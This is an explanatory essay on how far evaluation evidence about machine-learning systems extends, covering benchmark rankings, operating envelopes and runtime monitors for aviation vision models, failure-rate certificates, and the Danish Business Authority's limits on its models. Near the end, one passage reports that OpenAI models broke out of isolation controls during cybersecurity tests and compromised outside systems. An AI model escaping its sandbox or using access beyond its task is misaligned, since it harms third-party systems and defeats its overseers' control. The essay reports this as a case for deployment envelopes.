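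Reynolds calls a result projectible if the evidence justifies extending it to a particular set of new cases. The term comes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who pointed out that the same observations can support conflicting predictions. A good exam score fits both the hypothesis that a model can diagnose patients and the hypothesis that it can do so only when a doctor has already described them. The two hypotheses make different predictions about a patient who forgets to mention a symptom.

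Reynolds proposes that evaluators complete a projectibility declaration before they look at the final test data. The declaration's thirteen fields appear below, with illustrative entries for a plan that uses a study like Bean and colleagues' to justify offering the public a medical chatbot.

| Field | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|
| Source observations | Participants' answers to ten written scenarios |
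| Target | Adults deciding what to do about their own symptoms |
| Object | A fixed version of the model, with its settings and interface, and the person using it |
| Unit and population | One person with one health problem, and the rule for selecting both |
| Conditions | Use at home with no clinician present |
| Outcome and loss | Level of care chosen, with missed emergencies counted separately |
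| Period | Dates of the study and of the planned use |
| Defeaters (differences that could change the result) | Fear, rare conditions, poor English |
| Evidence design | A study of people with real symptoms, including conditions not used in development |
| Decision rule | Error rates at which the claim counts as supported, defeated or unresolved |
| Interface with other claims | Whether the study builds on the exam score or replaces it |
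| Transmission (what to carry over when combining studies) | Separate results for each condition, with their uncertainty |
| Update trigger | A new model version, a changed interface or a report of serious harm |

Setting the decision rule in advance prevents people from interpreting a close result however suits them. In a hypothetical example from Reynolds, a law firm wants 95 per cent confidence that the defect rate is no more than 3 per cent. One defect in 200 memos gives an upper bound of 2.35 per cent, which supports the claim. Two in 200 give an upper bound of 3.11 per cent, which leaves the claim unresolved even though the observed rate is only 1 per cent. For another type of request, the firm rejects the claim after finding 18 defects in 200.

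The interface field raises the possibility that a study of actual use makes the benchmark unnecessary. If a clinic measures how well its own patients do with a chatbot, it can decide whether to use it without knowing what the exam score means. The score may still help the clinic choose which chatbots to test. Reynolds accepts that evaluators can abuse the declaration by narrowing a claim until it passes, and that a completed form adds nothing if the evidence behind it is weak.

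### When a ranking is enough

Defenders of benchmarks can reply that nobody needs the score to predict performance in use, as long as the better model on the benchmark is also the better model in practice. For two models f and g, Raman and colleagues' formula gives

R_D(f) − R_D(g) ≈ [R_B(f) − R_B(g)] + Σₐ [Γₐ(f) − Γₐ(g)]

The models stay in the same order if the broken assumptions lower both models' performance by about the same amount, or if any difference between the two drops is smaller than the benchmark lead.

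This often happens in image classification. When researchers rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, models did 11 to 14 per cent worse but kept their order. In another study, 16 models kept almost the same order on other image-classification tasks. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet supports claims about which methods are better, but not about how often a model will be wrong elsewhere. In these comparisons only the images and categories changed, and the models did not have to interact with people. Rankings are also less reliable when models perform about equally well. When the organisers of the Fragile Families Challenge resampled the test data for school grades, the winner changed more than half the time.

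Working with users can change some models' performance more than others'. Llama 3 led Command R+ by 8.4 points when the models worked alone, but in conversation Command R+ mentioned a relevant condition 6.2 points more often. The margin of error on the 6.2-point difference is about 8 points, so the order may not have reversed, but Llama 3 almost certainly lost most of its lead. In the participants' final answers, Command R+ had the lowest average of the three models. Its ranking therefore depends on whether one measures its performance alone, the conditions it mentions in conversation or the participants' final answers.

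A larger comparison suggests that model rankings are more reliable for general ability than for safety. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Rankings largely agreed among knowledge tests, among reasoning tests, and between the two. Rankings on benchmarks for the same safety concept, such as bias or the refusal of harmful requests, often agreed weakly or not at all. Desai and colleagues point out that weak agreement does not prove that a benchmark is bad, because a safety concept may have several parts.

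The scoring method also affected the rankings. Benchmarks that used a language model as judge tended to rank models similarly, and sharing this method predicted agreement better than sharing a subject. Accuracy on BBQ, a widely reported test of social bias, correlated more closely with results on reasoning benchmarks than with results on other bias tests, so a buyer who chose the top model on BBQ might be choosing the one that is best at reasoning rather than the least biased.

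Even a perfect ranking compares only the models on the list. Hutchinson and colleagues distinguish whether a model is better than an alternative from whether it is good enough, and a patient's alternatives include using no model. Participants with any of the three chatbots did worse than the control group at naming relevant conditions, so a ranking of the three could not have identified the best choice.

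## Operating limits for learned components in aviation

A clinic that completes Reynolds's declaration writes down the people, conditions and dates for which a claim about a chatbot should hold. Aircraft designers have long expressed such limits as numbers in the flight envelope, and engineers now want to derive similar limits for learned components on board. One candidate is a camera system for landing, in which a neural network draws a box around the runway in each image and other software then calculates the aircraft's position from that box.

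### From the flight envelope to the network

*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) starts from the operational domain, which specifies all the foreseeable conditions in which the whole aircraft must work. The flight envelope is a simple example. When engineers divide the aircraft's requirements among its systems, they also divide this domain. Each part's share, with any refinements, is its operational design domain. Kaakai and colleagues distinguish the model's domain from that of the learned component, which includes the model and the software that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs.

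The worked example is a component used during takeoff. Its domain covers speeds from Mach 0 to Mach 0.4 (four tenths of the speed of sound) and altitudes from −1,300 to 15,000 feet. The developers have too little data on takeoffs from below sea level, so they limit the model to altitudes of zero feet or higher. The component must still handle an aircraft at −500 feet, for instance by detecting that it cannot use the model there.

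The upper speed limit contains an assumption about the aircraft. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 during takeoff. Nobody can tell from the limit alone whether the developers meant to exclude these aircraft or missed a requirement that they will discover in operation, when they have to raise the limit to Mach 0.5.

Kaakai and colleagues also describe two kinds of data that meet every written limit but should be excluded. "Novelty" data would fall outside the domain if the engineers had not omitted a parameter. "Inlier" data fall inside only because of a handling error, such as a wrong unit. For example, an altitude of 6,000 metres recorded as 6,000 feet would pass the takeoff limits, although the true altitude is nearly 20,000 feet. To reduce omissions, Kaakai and colleagues sort parameters into three groups, covering the environment, the aircraft's operation and the system's health.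 The last group includes whether the component must still work after a sensor fails.

### Aviation guidance in 2026

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has adopted the same vocabulary. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026, it describes assurance as evidence that a system works safely and reliably "within its declared operational domain" (EASA, 2026). It suggests that authorities ask applicants where that domain ends and what people should not use the system for.

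EASA's rules are still proposals. The latest final edition of its guidance, Issue 2 of a concept paper, dates from March 2024. EASA published a proposed Issue 3 on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026). It would add techniques such as reinforcement learning, and operations with no human present. In November 2025, EASA also proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* describes a second proposal, planned for 2026, that would incorporate these specifications into the rules for each area of aviation.

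Industry is writing its own standard, ED-324/ARP6983, through a joint committee of the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE. Kaakai and colleagues wrote their definitions partly for this document. When the draft went out for consultation in August 2025, slides from SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave June 2026 as the publication target. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026, and the supporting reports on use cases and reinforcement learning as expected in June 2027.

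Developers therefore have agreed terms and objectives, but according to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), EASA gives only limited guidance on how to turn assumptions about the whole system into limits for a network.

### A sample envelope for landing

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) defines a runway detector's envelope by six numerical ranges that describe a cone of normal approaches.

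| Parameter | Permitted values |
|---|---|
| Distance along the approach | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles (about 150 m to 5.6 km) |
| Vertical path angle | Descent of 2.2° to 3.8° |
| Lateral path angle | Up to 4° either side |
| Roll | −10° to 10° |
| Pitch | −8° to 0° |
| Yaw | −10° to 10° |
| Runway | Has distinctive markings, such as a centreline |
| Light and weather | Clear daylight, without fog, rain or other bad weather |
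| Excluded combinations | Positions inside the cones of two runways; positions and attitudes from which the runway is not fully visible in the image |

The exclusion for two runways matters at airports with parallel runways. Three nautical miles out, the cone extends about 390 metres to each side. If two parallel runways begin side by side, 400 metres apart, their cones overlap beyond about 1.5 nautical miles. An aircraft in the overlap is at a permitted distance and permitted angles for both runways, but it is outside the envelope because the detector could not determine which runway the pilot wants.

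The choice of parameters also matters. Suppose the engineers had specified height instead of the vertical angle. At the permitted angles, the aircraft's height ranges from about 6 metres at the near end of the cone to 369 metres at the far end. An envelope that listed height and distance as separate ranges would admit an aircraft 369 metres up and only 150 metres from the runway, which is not on any normal approach. On a plot of height against distance, the two ranges form a rectangle, and 78 per cent of it lies outside the cone. Most test cases drawn evenly from the rectangle would therefore be impossible landings, and a monitor that checked each range separately would accept them.

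This mistake is easy to make because most formats for specifying envelopes encourage it. Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, distinguishes the design domain, which may contain infinitely many situations, from its specification, a finite list of statements. The example is a car that may drive only on motorways, without pedestrians, at up to 60 km/h. Each statement compares one attribute with a fixed value, so the list can describe only a box. For this reason, Kaakai and colleagues draw their takeoff domain as a five-sided region. They count the excluded corners as "infeasible corner cases", which lie outside the domain even though each value is within its range.

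### Training and testing inside the envelope

Once developers have an envelope, they can check their data against it. Dario and colleagues used LARD, a public dataset made for this task, whose training images come from Google Earth. Of the 12,212 training images, 7,868 (64 per cent) lay inside the cone. The researchers removed the images outside it and split the others by runway, because pictures of the same runway are too similar to be independent tests. They trained a small object detector on 6,410 images of 22 runways and used five other runways for validation.

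If developers check coverage by dividing each of the six ranges into only three parts, they get 729 combinations, and the 6,410 images average about nine per combination. The envelope has no range for paint, surface or surroundings, and the variety in these comes from just 22 runways.

Dario and colleagues then tested the detector on 2,212 images of 79 new runways. They counted an image as an error if the detector missed the runway, drew a false box, or drew a box whose overlap with the true one was less than 70 per cent of the area the two boxes covered together. By this strict standard, the detector failed on 20.2 per cent of the images.

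### Monitors at the edge

The researchers added three runtime monitors in sequence. The first compares the aircraft's position and attitude with the cone. The second measures the image's brightness, saturation, number of edges, and entropy (how varied the pixels are), and rejects the image if any of these is extreme compared with the training data. The third runs after the detector and rejects its answer if values from the network's last internal layer fall outside the range seen with correct detections in training.

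The first three columns of figures in the table are percentages of all test images. The last column, calculated from them, is the error rate among the images the monitors accepted.

| Monitors | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct answers rejected | Errors among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | 20.2 |
| Position and attitude | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 19.6 |
| Image properties | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 19.9 |
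| Network values | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 18.1 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 17.7 |

Together the monitors roughly halved the errors that got through, from 20.2 to 10.5 per cent of all images. But they also rejected 40.8 per cent of the images, and rejecting that many at random would have reduced the errors to 12.0 per cent. Among the accepted images, the error rate was 17.7 per cent, compared with 20.2 per cent without the monitors. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reject too many correct answers for use in a safety-critical system. An aircraft takes many pictures during one approach, so it could do without some of them, but the experiment treated every image separately and doesn't show how many approaches could still have been completed.

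Unlike the other two, the first monitor enforces the limits of the claim, so it should reject an image from outside the cone even if the detector gets it right. However, the detector did only slightly worse outside the cone, failing on about 22 per cent of the images there and 20 per cent of those inside.

That monitor also requires the aircraft's position, which the camera system is supposed to work out. Dario and colleagues assume that satellite navigation and motion sensors supply the position and attitude. A rough position may be enough to check the cone, but if the satellite signal fails, the aircraft loses this check when it most needs the camera.

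### What the limits leave open in the image

In a second experiment, the researchers degraded the test images with excess brightness, blur from poor focus, frosted-glass blur, fog and random noise, each at three strengths. They left the recorded positions and attitudes unchanged, so the first monitor could not detect the degradation. The detector's error rate rose to 29.3 per cent with the heaviest fog, 61.6 per cent with the worst focus and 81.6 per cent with the heaviest noise.

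The written envelope excludes fog, but the dataset contains no record of the weather, so the monitor could not check for it. Noise and poor focus are a harder problem because the envelope does not mention them. A camera with a loose lens can take a useless picture in clear daylight, two miles from a well-marked runway. Distance, attitude and weather do not determine the pixels, so a network can receive images unlike anything in its training data even when every written condition holds.

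Engineers can also add limits on the image itself, and the second monitor is an attempt to do so. At the heaviest noise level, it caught every error only because it rejected every image. At the lightest level, it rejected 99.8 per cent of the images, although the detector was still right about 68 per cent of the time. With medium frosted blur, the monitor accepted too many images. The detector failed on 38.6 per cent of them, and the monitor missed errors on 32.7 per cent. The monitor's four summary figures cannot separate all the images that a network handles well from those it handles badly.

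### Deriving the limits from recorded data

If experts cannot list every dependence between parameters, they might infer the domain from recorded operations. The obvious method is to draw the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains every recorded point. Like separate ranges, the hull can include unsafe or physically impossible combinations, because it fills in any gaps between the points.

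Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, follow the points more closely. Each recorded state xᵢ has a local score αᵢ(x), which is 1 at the state itself and falls towards 0 with distance. They combine the scores into

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x))

and count a new state x as inside the domain if α(x) is at least some threshold. The typical gap between neighbouring points determines how quickly the local scores fall. The developers choose how many valid states they can afford to exclude, say 10 per cent, and set the threshold using recorded states held back for the purpose. If they also have examples from outside the domain, the method narrows the nearby scores until those examples fall well below the threshold.

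The researchers tried this on states from simplified versions of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system. They removed one region from the records of the vertical version and tested points from that region. The convex hull wrongly accepted 54.7 per cent of them, and the new method wrongly accepted 4.2 per cent. When the researchers supplied the region's points as examples from outside, the new method's figure fell to 0.55 per cent.

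This caution makes the method reject many valid states. At the 10 per cent setting, it recognised only 59.2 per cent of the test points that were truly inside the vertical system's domain and 46.1 per cent of those inside the horizontal system's, because the recorded flights did not cover large parts of either domain. The 10 per cent guarantee applies only to future states that resemble the recorded ones.

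Christensen and colleagues acknowledge a deeper limit of the method, which identifies where data are dense but not which conditions are safe. A dangerous condition that appears often in the records therefore falls inside the derived domain. If developers applied the method to LARD's training images, the domain would probably include much of the 36 per cent that Dario and colleagues removed. Someone still has to decide what the system is for, and the derived domain is most useful as a check on one defined by an expert, since each region where the two disagree indicates a missing limit or missing data.

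### A certificate from 3,000 trials

An envelope says where a claim should hold, and developers also need evidence that it does. One kind is a statistical certificate, an upper bound on the failure rate with a stated confidence. Suppose a system fails with probability p in each independent trial. The probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To support a rate below 0.001 at 95 per cent confidence, developers need enough trials that a system with a rate of 0.001 would pass them all at most 5 per cent of the time:

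0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

About 3,000 trials without a failure are therefore enough. If one trial fails, the developers would need roughly 4,740 trials in total, with no other failures, to make the same claim.

Each approach, rather than each image, counts as one trial of a landing system. A set of 3,000 images of 79 runways has about 38 images of each runway, and a detector that confuses one runway with a nearby road may do so in all 38. To get 3,000 trials, the developers would need 3,000 approaches, with runways, aircraft, times of day and weather in the same proportions as in service.

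Pai gives the reason in a definition. A trained network is deterministic, so for a given input it is always right or always wrong. Its failure probability comes entirely from how often each input occurs:

P(failure) = the sum of P(x) over every input x that the network gets wrong

If the frequencies P(x) change, the failure rate changes, even though the network is the same. Suppose a landing system fails once in 10,000 approaches in clear air and once in 100 in haze. If the developers run all 3,000 trials in clear air, they have a 74 per cent chance of seeing no failures and issuing the certificate. If a fifth of real approaches are in haze, the true rate is 0.8 × 0.0001 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.00208, more than twice the certified limit. If the trials had included the same mix of conditions as real approaches, the chance of seeing no failures would have been about 0.2 per cent.

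This puts two uses of the envelope in conflict. Developers want data spread across the whole domain, including rare conditions, to find weaknesses, but they need data in the proportions that occur in operation to certify a rate. They can reconcile the two by testing each condition separately and weighting the results by how often that condition occurs, but the weights are further assumptions.

Pai also shows how a safety objective determines how much evidence is needed. In the system that warns pilots of "No Entry" signs, the detector may fail to confirm a sign in at most 2 of 10,000 taxi operations. It confirms a sign when it detects it in at least 6 of 12 images. If misses are independent, the detector can miss the sign in up to 12.4 per cent of images and still meet the objective. Pai sets the requirement at 10 per cent to leave a margin. To measure the miss rate to within half of that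 margin at 99.9 per cent confidence, the developers need 26,393 independent samples. The independence assumption is the weak point here, as it was in SMIRK's tests.

### A proposal for regulators

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, want regulators to require such certificates. A public authority first sets an acceptable failure rate δ and a domain ε, the range of input variation the system must tolerate. A tester then measures whether the system meets the limit, without access to its internal workings. This separation is useful because it forces the authority to choose the acceptable risk in public, before the results are known. The certificate does not apply outside ε, so Levy and Perl rely on a runtime monitor to detect inputs outside that range and switch the system to a safe fallback.

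The measurement is less convincing at the low failure rates that aviation requires. The tester changes an input at random many times, records the highest score the network gives any wrong answer each time, fits a normal distribution to these scores and calculates how often a score would cross a failure threshold. Levy and Perl's example is an emergency-braking camera with a limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour. In a normal distribution, a probability of 10⁻⁹ lies about six standard deviations from the average, far beyond anything in an ordinary sample, so the result would depend on the assumption that the scores are normally distributed. In one comparison with exact counts, the method was off by 0.17 percentage points. That error is small for a failure rate near 5 per cent, but it is more than a million times the camera's limit.

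Levy and Perl also use Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on sampling error, to calculate the number of samples in advance. A margin of error of 10⁻⁹ at 99 per cent confidence would take about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ samples, or about 73,000 years on a computer testing a million a second. The braking example is a proof of concept and uses no measurements from a real system. Levy and Perl list a badly chosen ε among the threats to their method.

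They suggest narrowing or redefining ε until the scores follow a normal distribution, for example by testing a language model on changes of wording instead of typing errors. This remedy needs particular care because the new certificate may be valid but would not cover typing errors, which users will still make.

### Certificates when conditions drift

A study of electricity networks measured what happens when a certificate is used after its conditions no longer hold (Manoharan, 2026, *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift*). Grid operators must know whether the loss of any one line would overload another. A full calculation for every line is slow, so they use a quick estimate to decide which cases to skip. One option in the study is to set the cut-off from past data so that at most 15 per cent of the skipped cases would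 cause an overload. This certificate is valid as long as new data resemble the old.

Manoharan then increased the load on three standard test networks. The certificate held on one. On the other two, between 50 and 86 per cent of the skipped cases would have caused an overload. Updating the cut-off as results came in did not solve the problem. In the largest network under stress, the estimates predicted no overload for 97 per cent of the cases, but all of them would have caused one, so no cut-off could separate them.

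Manoharan's method solved this problem by collecting fresh evidence. In each new state of the network, it picks a random sample of cases, runs the full calculation on them and sets a new cut-off. In a comparison on the largest network, 67.1 per cent of the cases skipped under the old certificate would have caused overloads, against 1.1 per cent with the fresh sample. The new method needed 47 per cent of the full calculations. When a different control policy changed the conditions on another network, that share rose to 84 per cent, so the method saved less computation, but the overload rate among skipped cases stayed within the limit. The guarantee covers only that overall rate, not the safety of any particular line.

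The repair works because the operator can get the right answer within milliseconds by running the full calculation. A landing system has no such calculation, so to audit it in service, someone would have to label images after the flight or compare the camera-based output with a trusted navigation system. The certificate would lag behind the conditions by however long that took.

### Failures that no ordinary test can reveal

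Even a certificate with perfect sampling covers only the features that appear in the samples. Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, prove this with two models. Let v be an input feature that is zero in all the certification data, such as a sensor channel that becomes active only under stress. The first model ignores v, and the second is identical except that it adds W × v to its score. Both give the same answers on the certification data, so they have the same accuracy, calibration and results on every other measure that uses only inputs, predictions and correct labels. Once v is no longer zero, a large W can make the second model wrong.

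The theorem describes a strong form of underspecification. In practice, it means that a tester without access to a model's internals cannot rule out such a fault before conditions change. Levy and Perl present it as an advantage that their certificate does not require that access, but if v varies only outside ε, their method cannot distinguish the two models either.

Shakhovska and colleagues propose a "competence envelope" with a second condition. If ω stands for the operating conditions, the envelope is

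K = { ω : C(ω) ≥ 1 − α and F(ω) ≥ 1 − β }

where C measures how reliable the predictions are, F measures how closely the model's use of its inputs matches a reference, and α and β are the permitted shortfalls. The second model fails on F because it gives weight to v. The test needs a reference, however, so somebody must already know which inputs a sound model should use. For a table of sensor readings an engineer may know this. For the pixels of a runway image it is much harder to say. Developers who suspect a particular feature can also expose the fault with a stress test in which v is switched on, since the theorem concerns only data where it stays at zero.

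### Setting limits for a task nobody can specify

Critics of this approach can point out that an envelope for a learned component will always be incomplete because, as Devanbu and colleagues observed, engineers turn to machine learning where they cannot write a full specification. Dario and colleagues raise this difficulty themselves, and observe that authors use "operational design domain" both for the conditions that people ideally expect and for the part of those conditions that engineers can write down.

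They reply that engineers can still specify the conditions around the system, such as position, speed and weather. This is correct but limited. The limits on use do not have to explain how the network recognises anything. Engineers can require the aircraft to be within three nautical miles of a runway in clear daylight, and check the distance with instruments, even though nobody can write a rule for which pixels make up a runway.

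The reply does not cover the images that those conditions produce. The experiments with blur and noise showed that this set remains open, so evidence about it has to come from samples. Developers could shrink the set by approving the system one runway at a time, with pictures of each runway in different seasons, much as Burton and colleagues suggested confining cars to mapped districts. This would strengthen the developers' claim but limit the system to fewer airports.

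## Limits set around opaque models at the Danish Business Authority

Approving a landing system one runway at a time would match its surroundings to what the network can handle. Factories have long done the same for robots. A robot's work envelope is the space that its arm or tool can reach. Factories mark this space with stripes on the floor and keep people out, so the robot never has to recognise a person. Envelopment extends this practice to other machines by arranging their surroundings so that they can work safely despite their limited abilities.

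Asatiani, Malo and colleagues (2021), in *Sociotechnical Envelopment of Artificial Intelligence*, use a principle from the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby to explain why this works. A controller needs enough internal states to match the situations it can meet. Engineers can satisfy the principle by building a more capable machine or by reducing the number of situations the machine has to handle.

### From dishwashers to opaque models

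The philosopher Luciano Floridi brought the idea to AI. One of his examples is the dishwasher, which works well because its makers enclosed the task in a box. A humanoid robot at a kitchen sink would have to tell a plate from a tablet computer and know which pans scratch. Floridi expects driverless cars to succeed similarly, on roads that people have adapted to them.

Floridi uses envelopment to explain when machines succeed, while Robbins (2019), in *AI and the path to envelopment*, uses it to decide when they are acceptable. Robbins objects to the demand that every algorithm explain its decisions. A program that classifies moles as malignant or harmless may work well because it doesn't rely on reasons a person could put into words. Robbins argues that its reasoning can stay opaque if people know five other things about the program.

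| What people must know | What this covers | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Which people or things the examples represent | A skin-cancer detector trained mostly on fair skin does poorly on dark skin, and a clinic has no warning |
| Boundaries | The physical or virtual setting, and so the situations the machine may meet | An owner can check one floor for a robot vacuum cleaner, but a robot guiding a blind person outdoors could meet anything |
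| Inputs | The sensors and data feeds, and how they combine | An Amazon Echo took a private conversation for commands and sent a recording to an acquaintance, and owners could not tell which sounds would set it off |
| Function | The task, defined precisely enough to test | Nobody can measure success, and a Go program told only to stop its opponent winning might upset the board |
| Outputs | Everything the machine can do, including things its task does not need | A car that can reach 200 mph may do so at the wrong moment |

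A strict limit on one aspect of a model can make up for a loose limit on another. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, could receive live video from every security camera in the world and still only make legal moves. A driverless car has unlimited inputs and dangerous outputs. Robbins concludes that using the car is unethical if adapting the roads is too difficult.

Robbins's best case is a program that analyzes emergency calls and indicates to the operator whether the caller's voice pattern suggests a cardiac arrest. A false alarm may send an ambulance unnecessarily. If the program misses a cardiac arrest, Robbins reasons, the call proceeds as it would have without the program. That holds only if the operator ignores a negative result, but an operator who already suspected a cardiac arrest might drop the suspicion. None of the five headings covers how people react to the program's results.

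Robbins accepts that a machine can have a complete envelope and still do its job badly, or do a job it should not be given. The headings also cannot be used to tell apart models from the same underspecified pipeline. D'Amour and Heller's 50 copies of an image classifier would have had identical entries under all five headings, although they differed widely on pixelated photographs.

### Eight models at a business register

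Asatiani and colleagues looked for such limits at the Danish Business Authority, a government agency with about 700 employees that keeps a register of roughly 809,000 companies and receives about 292,000 annual statements a year. In 2017 it set up a Machine Learning Lab, whose data scientists build prototypes with case workers, the officials who check filings. A steering committee decides which prototypes go into use, and outside consultants install and maintain them.

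The study covers eight projects. Between August 2018 and October 2020, the researchers held 21 interviews with 14 people, covering everyone in the lab. One of the researchers, Per Rådberg Nagbøl, was a doctoral student half funded by the agency, and he kept a field diary there from September 2017. The researchers also checked the agency's code to confirm which model each project used.

| Project | What the model reads | What it returns | Type of model |
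|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | Image of a company's founding document | Probability that someone has signed it | Neural network |
| ID Verification | Photograph of an identity document | Text from the machine-readable strip | PassportEye, a ready-made program |
| Company Registration | Register data, annual statements, VAT reports | Probability of fraud | Gradient boosting (many small decision trees combined) |
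| Bankruptcy | Register data, annual statements | Probability of bankruptcy | Gradient boosting |
| Auditor's Statement | Text on the value of company assets | Probability of a violation | Random forest (also many decision trees) |
| Land and Buildings | Text on accounting policies | Probability of a violation | Random forest |
| Sector Code | Company's description of its activity | Probability of each industry code | Neural network |
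| Recommendation | Records of how people use the agency's website | Suggested content | Undecided |

The staff had not set out to apply Robbins's scheme. Asatiani and colleagues adopted it only after two rounds of analysing the interviews, when they noticed that the agency's practice closely resembled it. The study is therefore good evidence that organisations develop such limits on their own, but weaker evidence that Robbins's five headings are the right ones, since the researchers used them to sort the final results.

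### One limit of each kind

The agency set the boundary limit on the Signature model after a failed test. An outside tester submitted a picture of a wooden toy animal, and the model classified it as a signed document. The model had been trained only on scans and photographs of black-and-white documents. The agency added a filter that checks whether an image shows a document, and changed the workflow so that every image goes through the filter first. Because the filter acts on the input, the boundary and input categories overlap. Its task is also easier than that of the runway monitors, because a toy animal differs much more from a document than a blurred runway does from a clear one.

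The main limit on training data is that no model learns while in use. The lab trains a model on a chosen set of data and leaves it unchanged until somebody retrains it. *Challenges of Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box AI Systems* (Asatiani, Malo and colleagues, 2020), a companion paper on the same agency, adds that the lab had about 6,000 labelled documents. The lab kept some of them out of training as a test set and asked specialists whether that set accurately represented real filings.

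ID Verification needed a limit on its inputs. People photographed their documents in any light and at any angle, and PassportEye returned very poor results. The lab found that the program was sensitive to the angle, so it now rotates each image before relying on the result. This adapts the photographs to the program without excluding any of them.

The Signature model outputs only a probability, and a case worker looks at the document before the agency rejects it. If a company asks why its document was rejected, the case worker can answer that the signature is missing, instead of saying that the network decided "because of a variable 644 in the corner", as one data scientist put it.

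Asatiani and colleagues found no discussion of function limits, by which they mean decisions not to use a model for certain purposes. They think the law had already fixed each model's purpose. In one interview, however, the lab's leader came close to describing such a limit. As the lab began to use more data on personal incomes, which are secret in Denmark, the leader wanted extra controls to keep the model's use within the agency's original intentions.

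The agency also divides work among many small, loosely connected models, so that a fault in one has only local effects. Robbins considers a similar arrangement in a driverless car, where many algorithms use one another's outputs, and concludes that each algorithm and the whole system need an envelope. With the aircraft networks in the ACAS Xu study, a series of individually mild turns led to a near collision, which shows why checking the parts is not enough.

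### Limits that people enforce

Software enforces the document filter, but most of the other limits depend on staff. For some models, the lab suggests a threshold score above which the model raises a flag, and case workers may raise or lower that threshold. They can also "mute" a model, switching off its advice. In one case, they muted a model because they found its output useless, and the lab took it down for retraining.

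A limit that staff can move needs a record. Nagbøl and Müller (2020), in *X-RAI*, describe four forms that the agency made mandatory for all the lab's models:

- Before launch, staff describe the model's purpose, data, explainability and the consequences of its errors.
- They also write an evaluation plan, with the date of the first review, the percentage that counts as success or failure, and the conditions for retraining or muting the model.
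- At each review, a case worker who would normally do the task checks the model's classifications. Staff record the threshold, its history and the reason for any change, and decide whether to keep, retrain or shut down the model.
- If they choose retraining, they record the suspected cause and which old data they can reuse.

By the time of that paper, the agency had tried the plan on eight models but the review form on only three. *X-RAI* (2024) presents a version of the framework developed through six years of collaboration between the agency and the IT University of Copenhagen. *The Danish Business Authority's Approach to the Ongoing Evaluation of AI Systems* (Krancher, Nagbøl and Müller, 2025) describes how the agency looks for models that have become less accurate or more biased since launch. Much of this later research is not independent of the agency. According to the IT University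 of Copenhagen, the agency gave 956,657 kroner to the research project that produced the 2025 article.

### What the limits cost

Models that do not learn while in use go out of date. A case worker recalled that many bakeries had once committed fraud, but by the time of the interview the same businesses were selling flowers or making computers. A model trained on the old cases will keep flagging bakeries as suspicious until someone retrains it, which takes time from both data scientists and case workers.

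The agency also limited its choice of models. For Company Registration, it wanted case workers to see why the model had flagged a company, so it chose gradient boosting and rejected a deep neural network as too complex to explain. Gradient boosting is explainable only in a relative sense, since Asatiani and colleagues elsewhere give it as an example of a technique that makes decision trees much harder to explain. According to the companion paper, most such choices reduced performance only negligibly, but the paper gives no figures.

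Human checking takes a lot of staff time, and it is not entirely clear how much of it the agency does. The 2021 study reports that a case worker verifies every decision that a customer-facing model suggests. In the companion paper, Asatiani and colleagues describe case workers checking the documents that the Signature model judges incomplete or is unsure about, while those it accepts go on to the next stage of processing. Suppose the model reads 1,000 documents, 50 of them unsigned. It misses 5 of the unsigned documents and wrongly flags 20 signed ones. Case workers open the 65 flagged documents and clear the 20 signed ones, but they don't see the 5 that the model missed. To find those, they would have to open all 1,000, so the model would save them no work.

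Partial checking thus protects companies from wrongful rejection better than it protects the register from unsigned documents. The model wrongly accepted the toy animal, which is the kind of error that partial checking is less likely to catch.

Asatiani and colleagues judge that efficiency gains have outweighed the cost of human checks. Their study shows that an agency can organise its work around such limits. It reports no error rates from before and after the agency introduced them, so it does not show how many mistakes they prevent. Asatiani and colleagues also acknowledge that they could not study long-term effects.

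### Models with no single function

Envelopment seems to require a machine with a definite job. Robbins accepts this and excludes general AI because it would have many tasks and unlimited inputs. In 2019, Robbins added that such systems were not on the horizon. That reply is no longer enough, because language models now accept almost any text and perform a wide range of tasks.

A better reply is to use the harness as an envelope for each deployment of the model. In an example from Gertler, Floridi and colleagues, a research agent can reach only certain websites and one project folder, and it needs the user's approval to sign in anywhere or upload a file. These limits restrict what the model can read and do, even though the model has no single function. They do not supply Robbins's first item, knowledge of the training data, because a company that deploys somebody else's model often knows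 little about that data.

There is some evidence that these envelopes matter. Gertler and colleagues cite a report from OpenAI that its models broke through isolation controls during cybersecurity tests in July 2026 and compromised outside systems. The tests lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's products. In preliminary experiments afterwards, the products' harness and instructions could reduce the models' tendency to attack systems outside the task by a factor of more than 100. Unlike the dishwasher in Floridi's example, these models were able to break out of their envelope.

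### Who has to adapt

In *Configuration Work*, Alcaras and Ricci (2025) studied people using language models at work for seven months. They call the labour of making a generic system usable for a specific professional task "configuration work", and argue that language models do not straightforwardly automate or augment tasks.

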